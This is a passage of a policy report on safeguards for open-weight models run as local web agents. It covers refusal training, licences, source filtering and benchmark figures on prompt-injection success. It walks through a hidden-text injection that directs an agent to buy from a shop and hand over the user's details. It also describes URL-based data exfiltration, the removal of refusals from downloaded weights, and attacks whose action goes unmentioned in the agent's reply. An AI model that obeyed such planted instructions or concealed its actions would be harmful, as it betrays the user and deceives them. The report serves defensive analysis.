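# Who is responsible for safeguards when consumers run open models as local web agents

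## How a local web agent works and which protections a hosted service would have added

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. A local web agent is software on a user's own machine that uses such a model to search the web, read pages and take actions with tools, such as filling in an order form or sending a message. A consumer with a reasonably good home computer can now set one up in an afternoon using free software.

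Most people instead use AI through a website or app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the model stays on servers that a company controls. The company can check what goes in and what comes out, watch for abuse and close accounts. Protections like these are called provider-side safeguards. They run on the hosting company's servers, outside the user's control, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model locally.

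OpenClaw is a popular open-source program for running agents at home. *Local models*, a page of its documentation, says, "Local models do not provide hosted providers' safety filters," and advises users to choose tool permissions and defences that suit the model and the task. This leaves users with a job that a company would otherwise do. Whether they should have that responsibility has also become a political question. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the spread of Chinese open-weight models, and the limits of safeguards that developers control, with planned talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

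### The parts and who makes them

A local web agent has four technical parts, and usually a different supplier stands behind each.

The weights come from a model releaser, the organisation that trains a model and publishes the files. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), cumulative downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones by August 2025, and the gap had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen is the model family others adapt most often, with 151,448 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to figures from the site's report that Constellation Research reprinted in August 2026.

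In the same figures, the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a supplier that discussions of "the developer" tend to miss. Unsloth publishes quantized builds, which are copies that store each number at lower precision so that the model fits into less memory. Hugging Face's guide for OpenClaw users, *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), gives a command for local use that downloads Unsloth's build of a Qwen model, which it recommends for machines with 32 GB of memory. A consumer who follows the guide therefore runs a file that the model's original developer did not package.

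An inference runtime loads the model's weights and produces its output. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that the programmer Georgi Gerganov's release of llama.cpp in March 2023 made it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware. Ollama, whose runtime builds on llama.cpp, and LM Studio, a graphical program for browsing and running models, have made this easier.

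The agent framework gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are two of the best known. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) explains that a single long-running process in OpenClaw, the Gateway, handles sessions, messaging channels and tool calls. Because every tool call passes through the Gateway, the framework is the natural place on the user's machine to block one. However, OpenClaw has no single author to hold accountable for blocking these calls. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies autonomous agents, reports that more than 1,800 people have contributed code to it.

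The last part is the tool API, an outside service that the agent calls. The most important such service is web search, because few households can index the web themselves.

The user joins these parts together, often by following a guide. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes one for running OpenClaw, Ollama and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a gaming graphics card. NVIDIA opens the guide by warning that data exposure and malicious code execution "are real risks" and strongly recommending that users run OpenClaw on an isolated system and give it accounts other than their main ones. The user is the closest thing a local agent has to a manufacturer, a role that a single company fills for a hosted assistant by choosing all the parts and answering complaints about the result.

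### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a local web agent to find out how much of a dietary supplement to take each day and then order a bottle.

1. The framework adds its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools to the user's sentence. It sends the whole text to the runtime, at an address on the same computer.
2. The runtime feeds the text to the model, and the model generates a short structured message that names a tool, here web search, and the search terms. The model has no connection to the internet. Software must read the message and carry it out. OpenClaw runs a call only when it arrives in a proper form and names a tool that the user's set-up has registered; text that merely looks like a tool call stays text, and the program logs a warning.
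3. The framework sends the query to the search service. Until this moment nothing has left the house.
4. The framework fetches several of the pages in the results and appends their text to the conversation. One page is false. It gives a daily dose far above the safe one. It also holds a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to a human reader, which tells any AI agent to buy from one particular shop and to enter the user's saved personal details there.
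5. The runtime processes the longer text. Whatever the model generates next depends on all of it: the user's request, the sound pages, the false page and the hidden line.
6. The model produces an answer about the dose and a series of browser commands that place the order. The framework executes the commands if its permissions allow, with or without a question to the user first.

The false page can do harm in two ways. First, the model may misjudge the source and repeat the wrong dose, as a hurried person might. Second, the hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Injection works because the model receives the user's instructions and the fetched pages as one run of text. Labels can mark which is which, but nothing forces the model's output to respect them. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and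 security*, by security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), describes the general weakness: attackers can construct input that yields results of their choosing.

The two harms call for different defences. A detector that looks for hidden commands won't flag a page that states a wrong number. A list of trusted medical sites would keep the false page out, but a trusted site with a comment section can still contain an injection. Hosted agents are exposed to both harms too, because they read the same web.

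### The same request through a hosted assistant

Now the user types the same sentence into a hosted assistant that can search and shop.

A hosted service may first run the request through an input classifier, a program that screens text for forbidden purposes. Anthropic runs automated systems that screen queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The supplement question would pass such a screen, which targets grave and deliberate misuse, because this user means no harm. Much of what a hosted provider does protects third parties from the user, and only some of it protects the user from a bad web page.

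The next steps matter more to the supplement buyer. The provider chooses the search index behind its assistant and can drop a site from it for every customer at once. It can also scan fetched pages for hidden instructions before the model receives them, and use a classifier to check the answer for dangerous health advice. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this any one assistant does. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that an interface can conceal the layers on top of a model, such as content filters, so users cannot tell what the model produced alone.

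A hosted service can also monitor use across conversations. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company hosting a model can log and rate-limit its use, identify users and block any of them at any time, but can monitor local models little or not at all. In the supplement case, if a thousand customers' agents read the same poisoned page and all turn to the same unknown shop, the provider can look for that pattern, whereas a thousand people running agents at home would each see only one odd purchase.

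Accounts also let the provider link an age to each user, by asking for a birth date or estimating age from behaviour. The provider can then apply stricter rules to minors, while a downloaded model works the same for children and adults.

Finally, the provider can change the model or its filters on its own servers, and every customer gets the new version the next time they log in. Solaiman and colleagues list such silent changes as a drawback of hosted access, and a fixed version as an advantage of local hosting. But central updates are better for security, because a hosted service can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while each owner of a local installation has to install the fix. *ASTELD* cites checks from late March 2026 that found roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which could be taken over through flaws that were already publicly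 known.

The table sorts these safeguards by what happens to them when the model runs locally. The last three rows list protections that never depended on the model's host.

| Safeguard | What it would do for the supplement request | When the model runs locally |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Screen the request for forbidden purposes | Replaceable: the user can add a guard model, a separate model that classifies text under a written policy |
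| Output classifier | Check the dose advice before the user reads it | Replaceable in the same way |
| Scan for injected instructions | Catch the hidden line | Replaceable in part, by the framework or a guard model |
| Search-source controls | Keep the false page out of the results | Replaceable, by site lists in the framework or a stricter search service |
| Abuse monitoring | Spot the same bad page across many customers | Absent: a local log covers one household |
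| Account bans | Cut off a customer who misuses the model | Absent: nobody can revoke a downloaded copy |
| Age protections | Apply stricter rules to a minor | Absent from the model; a parent can restrict the computer |
| Central updates | Repair a weakness for everyone at once | Absent for the weights; replaceable for software that the user keeps current |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Decline some harmful requests | Unaffected, until somebody retrains the model |
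| The search service's own filters | Remove some bad sites | Unaffected, if the agent uses a remote service |
| Checks by the shop and the bank | Question a suspicious order | Unaffected |

Local users can replace the safeguards that act on a single conversation or machine, since in principle anyone with the text can run them. Other safeguards require seeing many users' activity at once or keeping control of the model after its release, so local users cannot restore them, however careful they are. For example, a user can rebuild the filters but will still have no one monitoring for attacks that are hitting many other users at the same time.

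Refusals are the one safeguard that releasers can ship inside the model file, but *Media Monitor* cites a finding that researchers can, with surprisingly little effort, retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

### A framework at home does not mean a model at home

People use "local agent" loosely for any framework that runs on the user's own computer. In many such set-ups, the model runs elsewhere, and the framework itself needs little computing power. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and five other frameworks on one machine without a graphics processor, because every model ran on a remote server. In such set-ups, the model's host can still filter and monitor traffic and ban users.

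Users can also run an open-weight model on someone else's server. Hugging Face recommends this to OpenClaw users who want the best open models or lack the hardware to run them. As with other hosted services, the user then reaches the model through a company, which decides what safeguards to add, if any. That company may not be the one that trained the model.

Users can easily switch between local and hosted models. Ollama's customers can move from a small model on their own machine to one with 400 billion parameters in the company's cloud by changing a single string in a command, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026). OpenClaw's documentation includes a configuration with a hosted Claude model as the first choice and a local model as the fallback. The framework switches between them turn by turn whenever the provider returns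 an error. In the supplement example, the agent could therefore do the research under Anthropic's filters and, after a brief outage, make the purchase without them, and the user might not notice the switch.

Mixed set-ups can also combine a local model with remote services. Even when the model runs entirely on the user's computer, the agent sends search terms to a search company, and every online shop it visits can detect its browser. The table above describes a fully local model that uses a remote search service. This is the most common form of local web agent in the strict sense, and the one for which responsibility is hardest to assign.

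### Why consumers do it, and how many

Privacy, cost and control come up in almost every account of why people run models locally. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) finds the same motives among organisations and adds that many of them do not address the accompanying risks. Hugging Face's guide promises home users "full privacy" and no charges for access to a model. Conversations with the model do stay private, but the agent's web searches do not. The guide also doesn't mention that a company unable to read a user's conversations cannot notice when something in them has gone wrong.

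Access is the other motive. In March 2026, Anthropic began limiting how its Pro and Max subscribers could use Claude models in open agent platforms. On 27 March, Hugging Face published a migration guide for people whose agents had stopped working. It offered them two alternatives, an open model on a hosted service or a fully local one, and described the hosted option as quicker. Some users therefore turned to local models because a provider had restricted their access, without having weighed filters against freedom.

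Hardware requirements keep many other people from running a local agent. OpenClaw's smallest curated local model needs at least 8 GiB of memory, and the developers warn that a model that can answer a short prompt may still fail at a full agent task. They tell LM Studio users to download the largest build available and avoid small or heavily quantized ones, which are the ones a cheap computer can run.

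*ASTELD*, which compiled its figures from other sites, reports that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly active users and over 500,000 running installations in April 2026. Ollama claims 8.9 million monthly active developers, twice as many as in January according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026). Both user counts include people who use hosted models.

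Other statistics are less relevant because they do not measure local use separately. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, but it covers people who build AI into applications and does not separate local from hosted use. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page records 10.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, from OpenClaw users. OpenRouter passes requests to hosted models, so its count leaves out every local run. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* describes the same gap in data on small models in general. The page does show that a great deal of OpenClaw use is hosted. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which publish open weights, supply most of the ten most-used models on the page.

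None of these sources gives the number of consumers who run a local model inside a local agent. For OpenClaw, that number is at most 3 million and may be far lower. Hosted assistants are much more widely used. 49% of American adults use chatbots, according to a survey in Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Arguments about who should protect these users often go astray on the word "responsible", which covers three different things.

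Several parties in the supplement example are responsible in the sense that they could prevent the harm. The search company could remove the false page from its results. OpenClaw's developers could make the program get the user's approval before it spends money. The model's releaser could train it to resist hidden commands better, and the user could check the dose against the label on the bottle.

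A party can also be responsible for preventing a harm because it has committed to do so, through a promise, a published policy or an accepted role. Being able to prevent the harm does not imply such a commitment. For example, a search company may be able to remove a page but never have said it would. In the local set-up, the user makes most of the commitments. NVIDIA's recipe requires the user to read and confirm a security disclaimer before continuing the installation.

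In the third, legal sense, a party is responsible if a court or regulator can make it pay or punish it. A disclaimer is evidence of who took on which duties, but it does not settle who is legally responsible, because the law can impose a duty that a party tried to decline, or hold no one responsible for a harm.

With a hosted assistant, the first two senses largely coincide, because the company that can filter the answer has usually published a policy saying that it does. Running the model at home separates them, and timing separates them further. A releaser has the most control over a model in the months before publication, before anyone has been harmed. By the time a user takes the wrong dose, the releaser can correct the next version but not the copy on that user's disk.

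## What model releasers build into the weights and what they pass on to others

A releaser does its safety work before publication, and a home user receives only the part that changed the weights. Two protections reach the user this way. Refusal training makes a model decline requests for help with, for example, weapons or fraud. Injection resistance makes it continue with the user's task when a web page contains instructions. The supplement buyer's request is harmless, so refusal training doesn't help, but the buyer depends heavily on injection resistance, which affects whether the agent follows the hidden line about the unknown shop.

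### How a releaser trains refusals

A model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse any type of request. Releasers train it to refuse in a later stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection did this for its first open-weight model.

Reflection gave a model its written safety policy and a request, and had it write several answers with reasoning for each. A judge model discarded answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model had to make the same judgements without seeing it. This matters for a downloaded model because someone else's agent framework writes the prompt.

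The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model answered new requests, a judge scored each answer, and training strengthened whatever scored well. Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one. It included harmless ones because a model can score perfectly on harmful requests by refusing everything. Even so, answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5% during this stage, while refusals of harmful ones rose by 8.3%. Reflection then merged this safety-trained version with one trained for coding and other skills, which reversed about half of the gain in refusals and nearly all of the loss in harmless answers.

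In Reflection's own test, the finished Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Other open models vary a great deal. On requests for help with fraud, Beam refused or redirected 92.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 51.1%. Reflection used much the same scoring method in the test as in training, which probably favours Beam.

Home users mostly run quantized copies, which Reflection also tested. A version of Beam that stores its numbers at 4-bit precision still refused or redirected 88.5% of harmful requests. Turning on web search lowered that rate slightly.

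A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still comply as an agent. In a separate simulation, a model playing a malicious user pressed each agent to take a harmful action over up to 15 turns. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b complied in 47.0% of cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complied in only 4.4%, although it had refused less often than gpt-oss in every category of the conversation test. Someone who chooses a model for an agent based on its chat refusals could easily pick the wrong one.

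### How a releaser trains resistance to injection

Developers use similar methods to train models to resist prompt injection, but this is harder to learn because the model has to judge an instruction by where it came from. A request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful wherever it appears, whereas "Buy from this shop" is a legitimate instruction when the user types it and an attack when a web page contains it.

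Beam's reinforcement learning included agent tasks with planted instructions and dangerous tool calls. The judge received the earlier conversation and the unsafe action, and scored whether the model took that action. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, StruQ, which trains a model on prompts that use delimiters to separate instructions from data.

This kind of training relies on the software around the model. Chat models use reserved markers to show where the user's turn or the developer's instructions begin. If a web page contains the same characters, some local runtimes convert them into a real marker, so text on the page can pass as a user's turn. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Prompt injection*, OpenAI and Anthropic clean up such text on their own servers, and OpenClaw strips it from fetched content for people who run their own models. The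 same weights can therefore be easier to hijack when run locally than on a provider's server.

### What ends when the user downloads the file

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a releaser can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner.

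Developers also lose the ability to monitor a model's use once they release its weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a developer can neither watch how people use a released model nor make them adopt a fix. They write for Z.AI, the Chinese company that releases the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

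Users can also remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, cites an Anthropic analysis that found modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Z.AI had held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly concluded that someone who hosts the earlier GLM-5.2 can get around its safeguards, however well they resist trick prompts.

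Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects a model for longer than adding defences afterwards. In research by UK AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it resisted deliberate retraining more than ten times as well. But it works by keeping a model ignorant of a subject, such as biological weapons. Casper and colleagues find that it does not make habits like refusal more durable, and it cannot teach a model to distrust a web page.

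Developers who adapt a model can also weaken its refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. A home user who picks one of the many adapted versions of a popular model may therefore get less protection than the original releaser measured.

People remove refusals from open models on purpose, and most of the resulting danger falls on others. Deliberate tampering is less of a worry for resistance to prompt injection, because hardly anyone wants an agent that obeys instructions on strangers' web pages. The lack of central updates hurts the supplement buyer more, because an attack that works on a popular open model keeps working on each copy until that copy's owner installs something better.

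### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a product review, and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the action and didn't mention it in its final reply. After an attack like this, the supplement buyer would be told that the bottle is on its way, but not which shop has their details.

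Attackers succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Their success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% against the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other open models were Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1 and SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist injection. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario where it was tested.

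Participants chose their own targets, so these rates are not a controlled comparison. The researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, leaving out screen-based attacks for models that cannot read images. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL. The rate for Kimi K2 was 30% when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it did not, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.5%. Closed models varied almost as widely, from 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro and lower rates for the Claude models. More of the attacks had originally worked on weak models than on strong ones, which somewhat exaggerates the differences.

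The organisers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the competition compared only the models. A model without those filters is closer to what a home user runs than to a hosted service.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in the re-run, attacks that beat robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but rarely the other way around. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A malicious web page that works against the best hosted agents will therefore probably work against agents people run at home.

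The organisers also published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that did not work on any closed model. Researchers can use them to build defences, but the attacks also work on copies of Qwen that nobody can patch.

In September 2025 CAISI reported a wide gap between Chinese and American models in resistance to agent hijacking. The report covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). CAISI based its tests on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions, and added attacks such as the mass theft of a user's files. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The 12-fold figure warrants some caution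 because it doesn't show how often either group followed the instructions, and because the Commerce Secretary promoted the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

By November 2026 the ranking of open models had changed a lot. Reflection ran each model through 949 episodes based on AgentDojo, in which an email or other tool result contained a message made to look as if it came from the user. It ran them once with no added defence and once with a short policy in the prompt that the agent should ignore instructions in tool results.

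| Open-weight model | Attacks that succeeded, no added defence | Attacks that succeeded, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

The successors to the Chinese models that trailed in 2025 are near zero, and the American gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is close to the bottom. However, the planted message was the same every time, while real attackers change their wording when it fails. Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts succeeded in most scenarios. OpenClaw's documentation gives a similar warning, citing success rates above 80% against the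 best published defences once attackers adapt.

Few home computers can run any of the models in the table. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, as Vonk notes. The evidence on models that do fit on home computers is older and less encouraging.

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published tests of 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, with attacks planted in files, web content and program output. Seven were open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Attacks succeeded in 10.4% of runs against Qwen3-4B, the best of the seven, and 29.9% against Llama-3.2-3B, the worst. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested instructions planted in documents, found much higher rates for open models: 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% for Mistral-7B. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.7%.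 Those three open models are at least two years old, and the rate for GPT-4o, a closed model from the same period, was 55.8%, so a good part of the gap between them and Claude Sonnet 5 probably reflects age.

None of these tests includes the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that NVIDIA's guide installs, so a user who follows the guide has to guess how it would perform from the results for related models.

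### Whether size or openness explains the gap

Whether a model is open explains little about how easily it is fooled once the comparison includes a range of closed models. The worst performer in Gray Swan's competition was closed. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the published rates average about 20% for the seven open models and 19% for the twelve closed ones. The closed group does so badly because it includes several cheap or old models, which shows that running on a company's server does not make a model hard to fool.

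Size has no steady effect either. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model did better. Among the Qwen models, the larger ones did worse. Attackers succeeded in 25.7% of runs against the model with 32 billion parameters, 20.9% against the one with 14 billion and 10.4% against the newer one with 4 billion. Reflection's highest rate was for Inkling 1T, one of the largest models it tested.

Greater skill can even make an attack harder to notice, because the user still sees a finished job. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, often because it treated them as steps the task required, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

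A model's robustness seems to depend more on its family and training recipe than on its general ability, as Dziemian and colleagues conclude. Reflection's figures fit this view, with the attack success rate falling from 17.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to zero for its successor, V4.1 Flash. But special training doesn't guarantee robustness, and participants in the competition produced about as many successful attacks for the re-run set on SecAlign, which had such training, as on Kimi K2.

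If training is the main cause, the releaser has more power over this risk than anyone else in the chain. For now, many home users benefit less because their hardware limits them to small models, while much of the effort goes into large ones. OpenClaw's page advises users to avoid older, weaker or smaller models for any agent with tools. It advises those who must use a small model to turn off web search and the browser unless they tightly control what the agent reads. Taken literally, this advice rules out a local web agent for most people with an ordinary computer. To show how much model choice matters, the page quotes the competition's results for four models, all closed.

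### What the releasers' documents hand over

A releaser can also publish warnings and rules with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, a page that describes a model and its limits. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2%, and 85.0% stated a licence. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, the releaser's list of forbidden uses.

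The safety fields in model cards often contain little detail. Many cards include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of how the developer tested it or when the safeguards fail. The amount of safety information depends on who made the model and has almost no relation to the model's popularity. Chae and colleagues found both sparse and fuller documentation among widely used families such as gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Mistral.

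The main model families also put their rules in different places. The table shows where things stood in January 2026 according to Chae and colleagues, except for the GLM entry, which comes from noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which notes that GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence.

| Model family | Licence | Where the releaser forbids particular uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta's own community licence | In a policy that forms part of the licence |
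| Gemma | Google's own terms | In a separate policy that model cards mention |
| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0, occasionally MIT | In a separate policy that neither the cards nor the licences mention |
| DeepSeek, full models | DeepSeek's own agreement | In an attachment to the agreement |
| DeepSeek, distilled models | MIT, plus the licence of the model they build on | In the other model's licence, if it has restrictions |
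| GLM-5.2 | MIT | Nowhere in the licence |

All these rules govern the user's conduct. The supplement buyer breaks none of them, and they don't protect the buyer from a bad web page. To get that protection, a user needs to know which tools are safe to connect and what checks to add.

Z.AI and Concordia AI address that question in general terms. Tse and colleagues write that open release moves oversight and mitigation "from the original developer to the downstream ecosystem". That ecosystem could include framework developers, search companies, businesses and people at home, and the phrase gives none of them a specific duty. Their framework also applies only to models near the frontier of capability, which excludes most models that fit on a home computer. Reflection's formal risk ratings cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not prompt injection,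 which Reflection tested for separately.

Reflection does offer one concrete safeguard, the short policy in the right-hand column of the earlier table, which it has published in full. The policy cut successful attacks on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1% and on gpt-oss-120b from 32.5% to 5.2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also found that explicit instructions of this kind cut attacks sharply, though one Gemma model became noticeably worse at its tasks. However, Reflection supplies its policy in Mirror, its own agent framework, and someone who runs Beam in OpenClaw gets OpenClaw's instructions instead. The benefit therefore depends on two organisations that have no agreement with each other.

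Some releasers publish filters or guard models alongside the weights. UK AISI notes that users can trivially disable these additions, but that they still help against accidents. The ease of disabling them matters when the threat comes from the user. A user who wants protection will leave the filter on, provided that somebody has supplied one and the framework makes it easy to connect.

### Why a use policy binds so weakly

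Chae and colleagues explain that open-source licences give permission to everyone, and nobody has to accept them first. A separate acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, looks like a contract, and to bind a user it needs that person's consent or at least fair notice. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a policy that the model card never mentions gives even less notice.

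The licence may also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and share a work, and it sets out all the conditions for passing on copies. A releaser that adds a policy forbidding certain uses is trying to take back some of the rights the licence has already granted. The releaser also cannot write the ban into the licence and still meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out discrimination against fields of use. Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500, mostly combine Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy and so have this conflict.

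A custom licence like Llama's avoids the contradiction because the restrictions are part of the permission, but it still has weaknesses. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which may not cover model weights because the law requires a human author. If it doesn't, a releaser would have to rely on a contract and show that the user agreed to it. Even a valid restriction can be enforced only if someone notices a breach, and the releaser cannot see what happens on a home computer.

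A policy can still influence a business that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it has much less influence on an anonymous person at home. It also does little to settle who should compensate a user whose agent goes wrong.

### What model hubs can add

Most users get their models from a hub such as Hugging Face or through a program that downloads from one. The hub is therefore the last place where anyone can show the user a warning or set a condition. Hugging Face's model cards already have a standard format with a machine-readable header, but the sections on risks and limitations are optional.

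A hub could also require people to accept a model's use policy before they download it, which would supply the consent and notice that Chae and colleagues find missing. It could label versions whose refusals someone has removed, or decline to host them. If a third party strips out a model's refusals and posts the result on a hub, the hub can delete the upload and close the account, so Vonk goes too far in describing that party as answerable to no one. These measures are the closest open-weight equivalent to a hosted provider's account ban, although they don't affect copies that people already have.

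Labelling depends on knowing where a model came from. Chae and colleagues find that model cards rarely disclose in a standard way which other models shaped a model's behaviour, for example by generating its training data. Popular models have too many adaptations to check by hand. UK AISI describes techniques for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights. People can evade these techniques with some effort, but the institute thinks the main barrier is getting them built into the platforms that distribute models.

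Gates and labels also have to be copied to each re-upload. Any condition Alibaba attached to its original Qwen page would have to appear on the page for Unsloth's build. Even then, a user can install the model without opening either page by pasting the command from Hugging Face's guide into a terminal.

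## Who filters the websites and search results an agent reads

A model that resists every hidden command can still repeat a wrong dose from a web page. Source filtering, which means deciding which websites and search results may reach the model, could keep that page out. In a home set-up, the search company, the framework and the user each control part of the filtering, and the model itself controls some of the settings.

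### From the query to the model's context

The model first writes a search query, and its wording can narrow the sources. Brave, the first search service that OpenClaw looks for, accepts operators such as "site:", which limits results to one website. If the model limits the supplement query to a public health agency's site, the false page cannot appear in the results. The user can ask for this in the agent's standing instructions, but whether each query includes the limit still depends on the model.

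The framework then sends the query to a search service. *Web search*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, lists 16 of them. If the user hasn't chosen one, OpenClaw checks them in a fixed order and uses the first for which it finds an account key or similar credential. If that service fails, it tries the next. The services filter differently, so a brief outage can change the kind of material that reaches the model. Users can avoid this by selecting a service by name, because OpenClaw never replaces an explicit choice.

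These rules also change between versions. When OpenClaw found no key, it used to fall back on DuckDuckGo, which needs no account. It now uses most free services only if the user selects them.

The search company has the most powerful filter on this path. It decides what its index contains, which results to drop and which to put first. OpenClaw requests five results by default and passes on each one's title and address, plus a snippet, date and site name where the service supplies them. It discards raw scores. If a search company rated pages for trustworthiness, the rating would not reach the model through OpenClaw's standard search tool.

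Some services, including Gemini and Grok, return a written answer with citations instead of a list of results. A local model that uses one of them receives a summary written by another company's hosted model, which has already selected the sources.

Next, the framework fetches pages with a tool that, according to OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, is on by default and downloads them directly to the user's machine. The tool refuses private network addresses, which belong to devices such as a home router, and checks again whenever a page redirects. Without this rule, a malicious page could send the agent to the router's settings screen, which a stranger on the internet normally cannot reach. OSV's *OpenClaw has incomplete IPv4 special-use SSRF blocking in web fetch guard*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a low-severity gap in the rule from February 2026, when the tool failed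 to recognise several reserved address ranges.

The fetch tool comes with no built-in list of bad public websites. Users can block sites by adding them to the `blockedHostnames` setting, which is empty by default. The `allowedHostnames` setting makes exceptions to the ban on private addresses but, despite its name, does not limit the agent to approved websites.

A search company's filters do not cover page fetching, because the model can request an address that never appeared in the results, such as a link on a page it has just read. Fetching can also leak private data. Willison (2025) describes a common attack in which instructions on a page direct the model to put such data into a web address and fetch it, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Anthropic's hosted fetch tool blocks addresses that Claude made up. It also accepts an optional list of allowed domains, which Willison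 considers a much stronger protection. OpenClaw's fetch tool requests any public address that the user has not blocked.

Finally, before the text enters the model's context, OpenClaw removes any text that a page hides with certain styling tricks, such as shrinking it to nothing. This could catch some hidden instructions, although OpenClaw does not mention white text on a white background, the trick in the supplement example. OpenClaw also labels everything it retrieves as untrusted. A medical journal and a scam shop get the same label, so it cannot help the model choose between two doses.

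### Who controls the site lists in OpenClaw

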